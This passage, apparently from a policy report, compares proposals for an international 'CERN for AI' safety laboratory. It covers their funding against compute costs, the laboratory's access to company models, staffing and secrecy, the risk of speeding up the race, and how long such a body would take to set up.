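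France, Germany and the Commission also plan a European Frontier AI Initiative, which comes closer to what Hoos wants. They promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, and CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* dates its launch to the first quarter of 2026. Progress since then is hard to see. The Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* schedules the forum's first meeting for 23 April. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes the non-profit laboratory as still being planned. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry updated in late July, presents the initiative as a way to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance. No site or budget for the laboratory seems to be public.

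In a related competition, EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered the best proposal up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year. The Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. This joint European project has real resources, but its purpose is to build a model, and safety research is at most a part of it.

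### A single builder

The most ambitious proposals would replace competition between developers. Under a plan called MAGIC, one international body would do all high-risk AI research and release its discoveries only after showing they were safe. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on compute. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares the limit to existing controls on uranium.

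The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a similar plan with two institutions. One facility would host all training runs for frontier models, and a separate agency would check that none took place elsewhere. Countries that accepted the checks would receive the facility's models, and only they could import large numbers of AI chips. Membership would thus give countries a benefit they could not easily get otherwise.

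Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian development effort. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, from December 2024, he admitted that the idea had a "low policy readiness level". He thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that took account of what companies and governments want. According to PYMNTS, researchers at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, have since worked on the design of a joint laboratory for use if governments become willing to coordinate much more closely.

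| Proposal | Main task | Money | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research | None | None |
| Jones's research centre | Safety and social effects | None | None |
| RAISE | AI for other sciences | €107 million | A network |
| European Frontier AI Initiative | More reliable frontier models | Promised, amount not public | Not announced |
| MAGIC and similar plans | All frontier development | None | None |

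The proposals need very different amounts of political agreement. A few governments could set up a safety laboratory while companies continued as before. A single builder would work only if the United States, China and their companies all stopped competing and inspectors could detect cheating. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare such a monopoly with American plans from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. They think joint safety research might succeed even if the larger schemes fail.

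### What CERN's budget would buy

CERN's members pay over 40 times as much in one year as the backers of the Alignment Project raised for its first round. But a leading AI company spends much more on computing than CERN's entire budget. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and the leading companies have greatly increased their spending since.

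| | Approximate amount | Multiple of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 1 |
| CERN's members, 2026 | £1.15 billion | 43 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 | £5.5 billion | 200 |
| CFG's proposed laboratory, per year | £9–10 billion | 350 |

If a laboratory could rent AI chips for $3 an hour each, CERN's 2026 budget of about $1.5 billion would pay for some 57,000 chips running all year (1.5 × 10⁹ / (3 × 8,760)). If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a declared training run, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 51 days. The Alignment Project's £27 million would rent fewer than 1,400 chips for a year, and that many chips would need almost six years to complete the same run. The laboratory would also have to pay its staff, so it could rent fewer chips and the run would take longer.

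That is a great deal of compute for safety research, which seldom requires training the largest possible model. A laboratory on this scale could train several medium-sized models with and without dangerous biology in their data and compare the results, or test whether an alignment method keeps working as models grow. University centres could not run these experiments. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist in California, thinks shared academic centres with budgets of $10–100 million are at least a hundred times too small for large-scale research, and proposes a project the size of CERN's collider instead.

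CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the companies by 2026. A standard rack of 36 draws about 120 kilowatts, so the whole set would need roughly 670 megawatts, more than three times CERN's peak demand. CFG also estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that was sufficient when governments agreed on it would cover less than a tenth of the cost two years later (1 / 3.5² ≈ 0.08).

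CERN has never had this problem. The Large Hadron Collider took about a decade to build and has been the most powerful collider in the world ever since. Jones points out that a data centre is easier to expand than a collider, because engineers can add servers as money arrives. But they would also have to replace the servers every few years.

### Access to the companies' models

CERN's members own the machine that physicists want to use, whereas the models that safety researchers most want to study belong to private companies, and a joint laboratory would need those companies' permission to study them. A researcher with full access could copy a model's files, and even one who could only ask it questions might learn enough to imitate it or work out how the company trained it. Giving a laboratory access would therefore be a commercial risk for the companies and, if a dangerous model leaked,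 a security risk for everyone.

Supporters reply that the access researchers need depends on their work. Evaluations seldom require a model's weights. Interpretability research does require them, but it can often use an older model. The laboratory could also keep projects separate from one another and admit only some countries. This reply is stronger than it was in 2023 because the best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by about a year at most. A laboratory could do much of its work on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

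It would still miss the problems for which early warning is most valuable, those that appear first in the newest models. Companies have shown some willingness to cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models in 2025. But those models were already public, and a company that allows a competitor to test them may not let twenty governments examine an unfinished model. Jones doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without a legal duty behind them.

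A laboratory that depends on companies for access may also become reluctant to criticise them. Jones thinks CERN's structure offers some protection, because a council of many states is harder for a company to influence than a single ministry. That protects the laboratory's budget and appointments, but it does not help much if a company can end an embarrassing project by withdrawing access to its model.

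### Staff and secrecy

A particle physicist who wants to use the most powerful collider has to work with CERN, even if another employer pays more. In AI, companies have the best equipment and also pay the highest salaries, so a public laboratory would have to attract people by offering independence, openness and freedom from commercial deadlines. Hoos thinks it could be a "beacon" for global talent, while CFG lists competitive salaries among the conditions for success.

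If the laboratory did recruit well, it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers at those companies can notice a problem during training and argue for a delay, while those at the laboratory would learn of it later. The plan for an AI Safety Project would reduce this loss through joint appointments, which would let researchers spend part of the week at a company. Such appointments are common in academic science, but companies would probably restrict what these researchers could tell the laboratory. The Alignment Project avoided the problem by paying researchers where they already worked.

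CERN's rule on publication would also need changing. A laboratory that studies how models could help build biological weapons cannot publish everything. It also could not honestly promise to have no concern with military matters, because governments use the same models for hacking and intelligence. CFG suggests tiers of membership, with only trusted countries seeing the most sensitive technology. That would protect secrets, but countries in the lower tier would be paying for results they could not check. China would presumably be in the lower tier of any laboratory that the United States or Europe founded.

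It might be better to divide the work by subject. The laboratory could work only on areas of mutual interest, such as verification, and publish all its work, leaving hacking and virology to national institutes. Its remit would be smaller, but it could keep most of CERN's openness and admit rival countries as full members.

### The risk of speeding AI up

A joint laboratory intended to make AI safer could also make it more capable. This risk is greatest in the European plans, which aim partly to catch up in AI. The Frontier AI Initiative's founders want models that are both more capable and more reliable, and intend to hand successful projects to private investors. CFG replies that Europe would develop more trustworthy AI, and that a non-profit would face less pressure to release models early. Both may be true, but another competitor near the frontier would also give the existing ones a reason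 to hurry.

A safety-only laboratory poses a smaller danger of speeding up the race, but that danger is harder to define because much alignment research is dual-use. Someone would have to review projects before they began and again before publication, and member states would disagree about borderline cases. Supporters of a single builder argue that without competitors there would be no race to speed up. But one institution would then control the most powerful technology in the world, and its members would have to trust whoever ran it.

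*A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead* argues that a joint laboratory would realistically be another lab trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. According to the post, a version in which the companies pause and merge their efforts would help but is unrealistic. The post recommends a treaty on red lines first, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

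This argument works well against the European plans and the single-builder proposal, but less well against a modest safety laboratory, which is neither a competitor nor a merger. The post also assumes that political will is scarcer than research. That is probably right for abuses that companies could prevent with methods they already have. It is less convincing for inspections, because an agency cannot check compliance until verification methods exist. A joint laboratory would be a natural place to develop them, and inspectors would be among its main users.

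### The years before opening

CERN took almost five years from de Broglie's proposal to a treaty in force, and about three more to start its first accelerator. ITER took 21 years from the Geneva summit to a signed agreement. CERN's members are no quicker with large decisions today. According to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), they aim to be ready to decide on their next collider by 2028, after a planning process that has already lasted several years. If an AI laboratory took five years to set up, its founders would be designing it now for the models of 2031, about which they can know very little.

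Jones thinks a new international body is harder to start today than it was just after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies are in two countries that are close to a new cold war with each other. ITER suggests that rivals can still share a laboratory, but when they signed the agreement, fusion was decades away from the market and no government expected it to decide the balance of power.

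Several of the proposals try to avoid the wait for a treaty. CFG's lawyers found that the EU could set up its laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a partnership allowed under existing EU law, though China and the United States could hardly become equal members of an EU body. CFG also points to the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government created quickly inside its own administration. The AI Safety Project could begin with a contract between a few governments and companies. A contract would be faster than a treaty but easier to abandon. The Alignment Project, for example, has had no second round.

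CERN's founders began work before the treaty took effect. The provisional agreement of 1952 created a council to plan the laboratory, and scientists were designing accelerators while national parliaments considered the treaty. Governments could do the same for AI by renting compute and hiring a small team for two or three years to work on verification and open-weight models while diplomats negotiated a permanent budget. The members would keep the research even if the negotiations failed.
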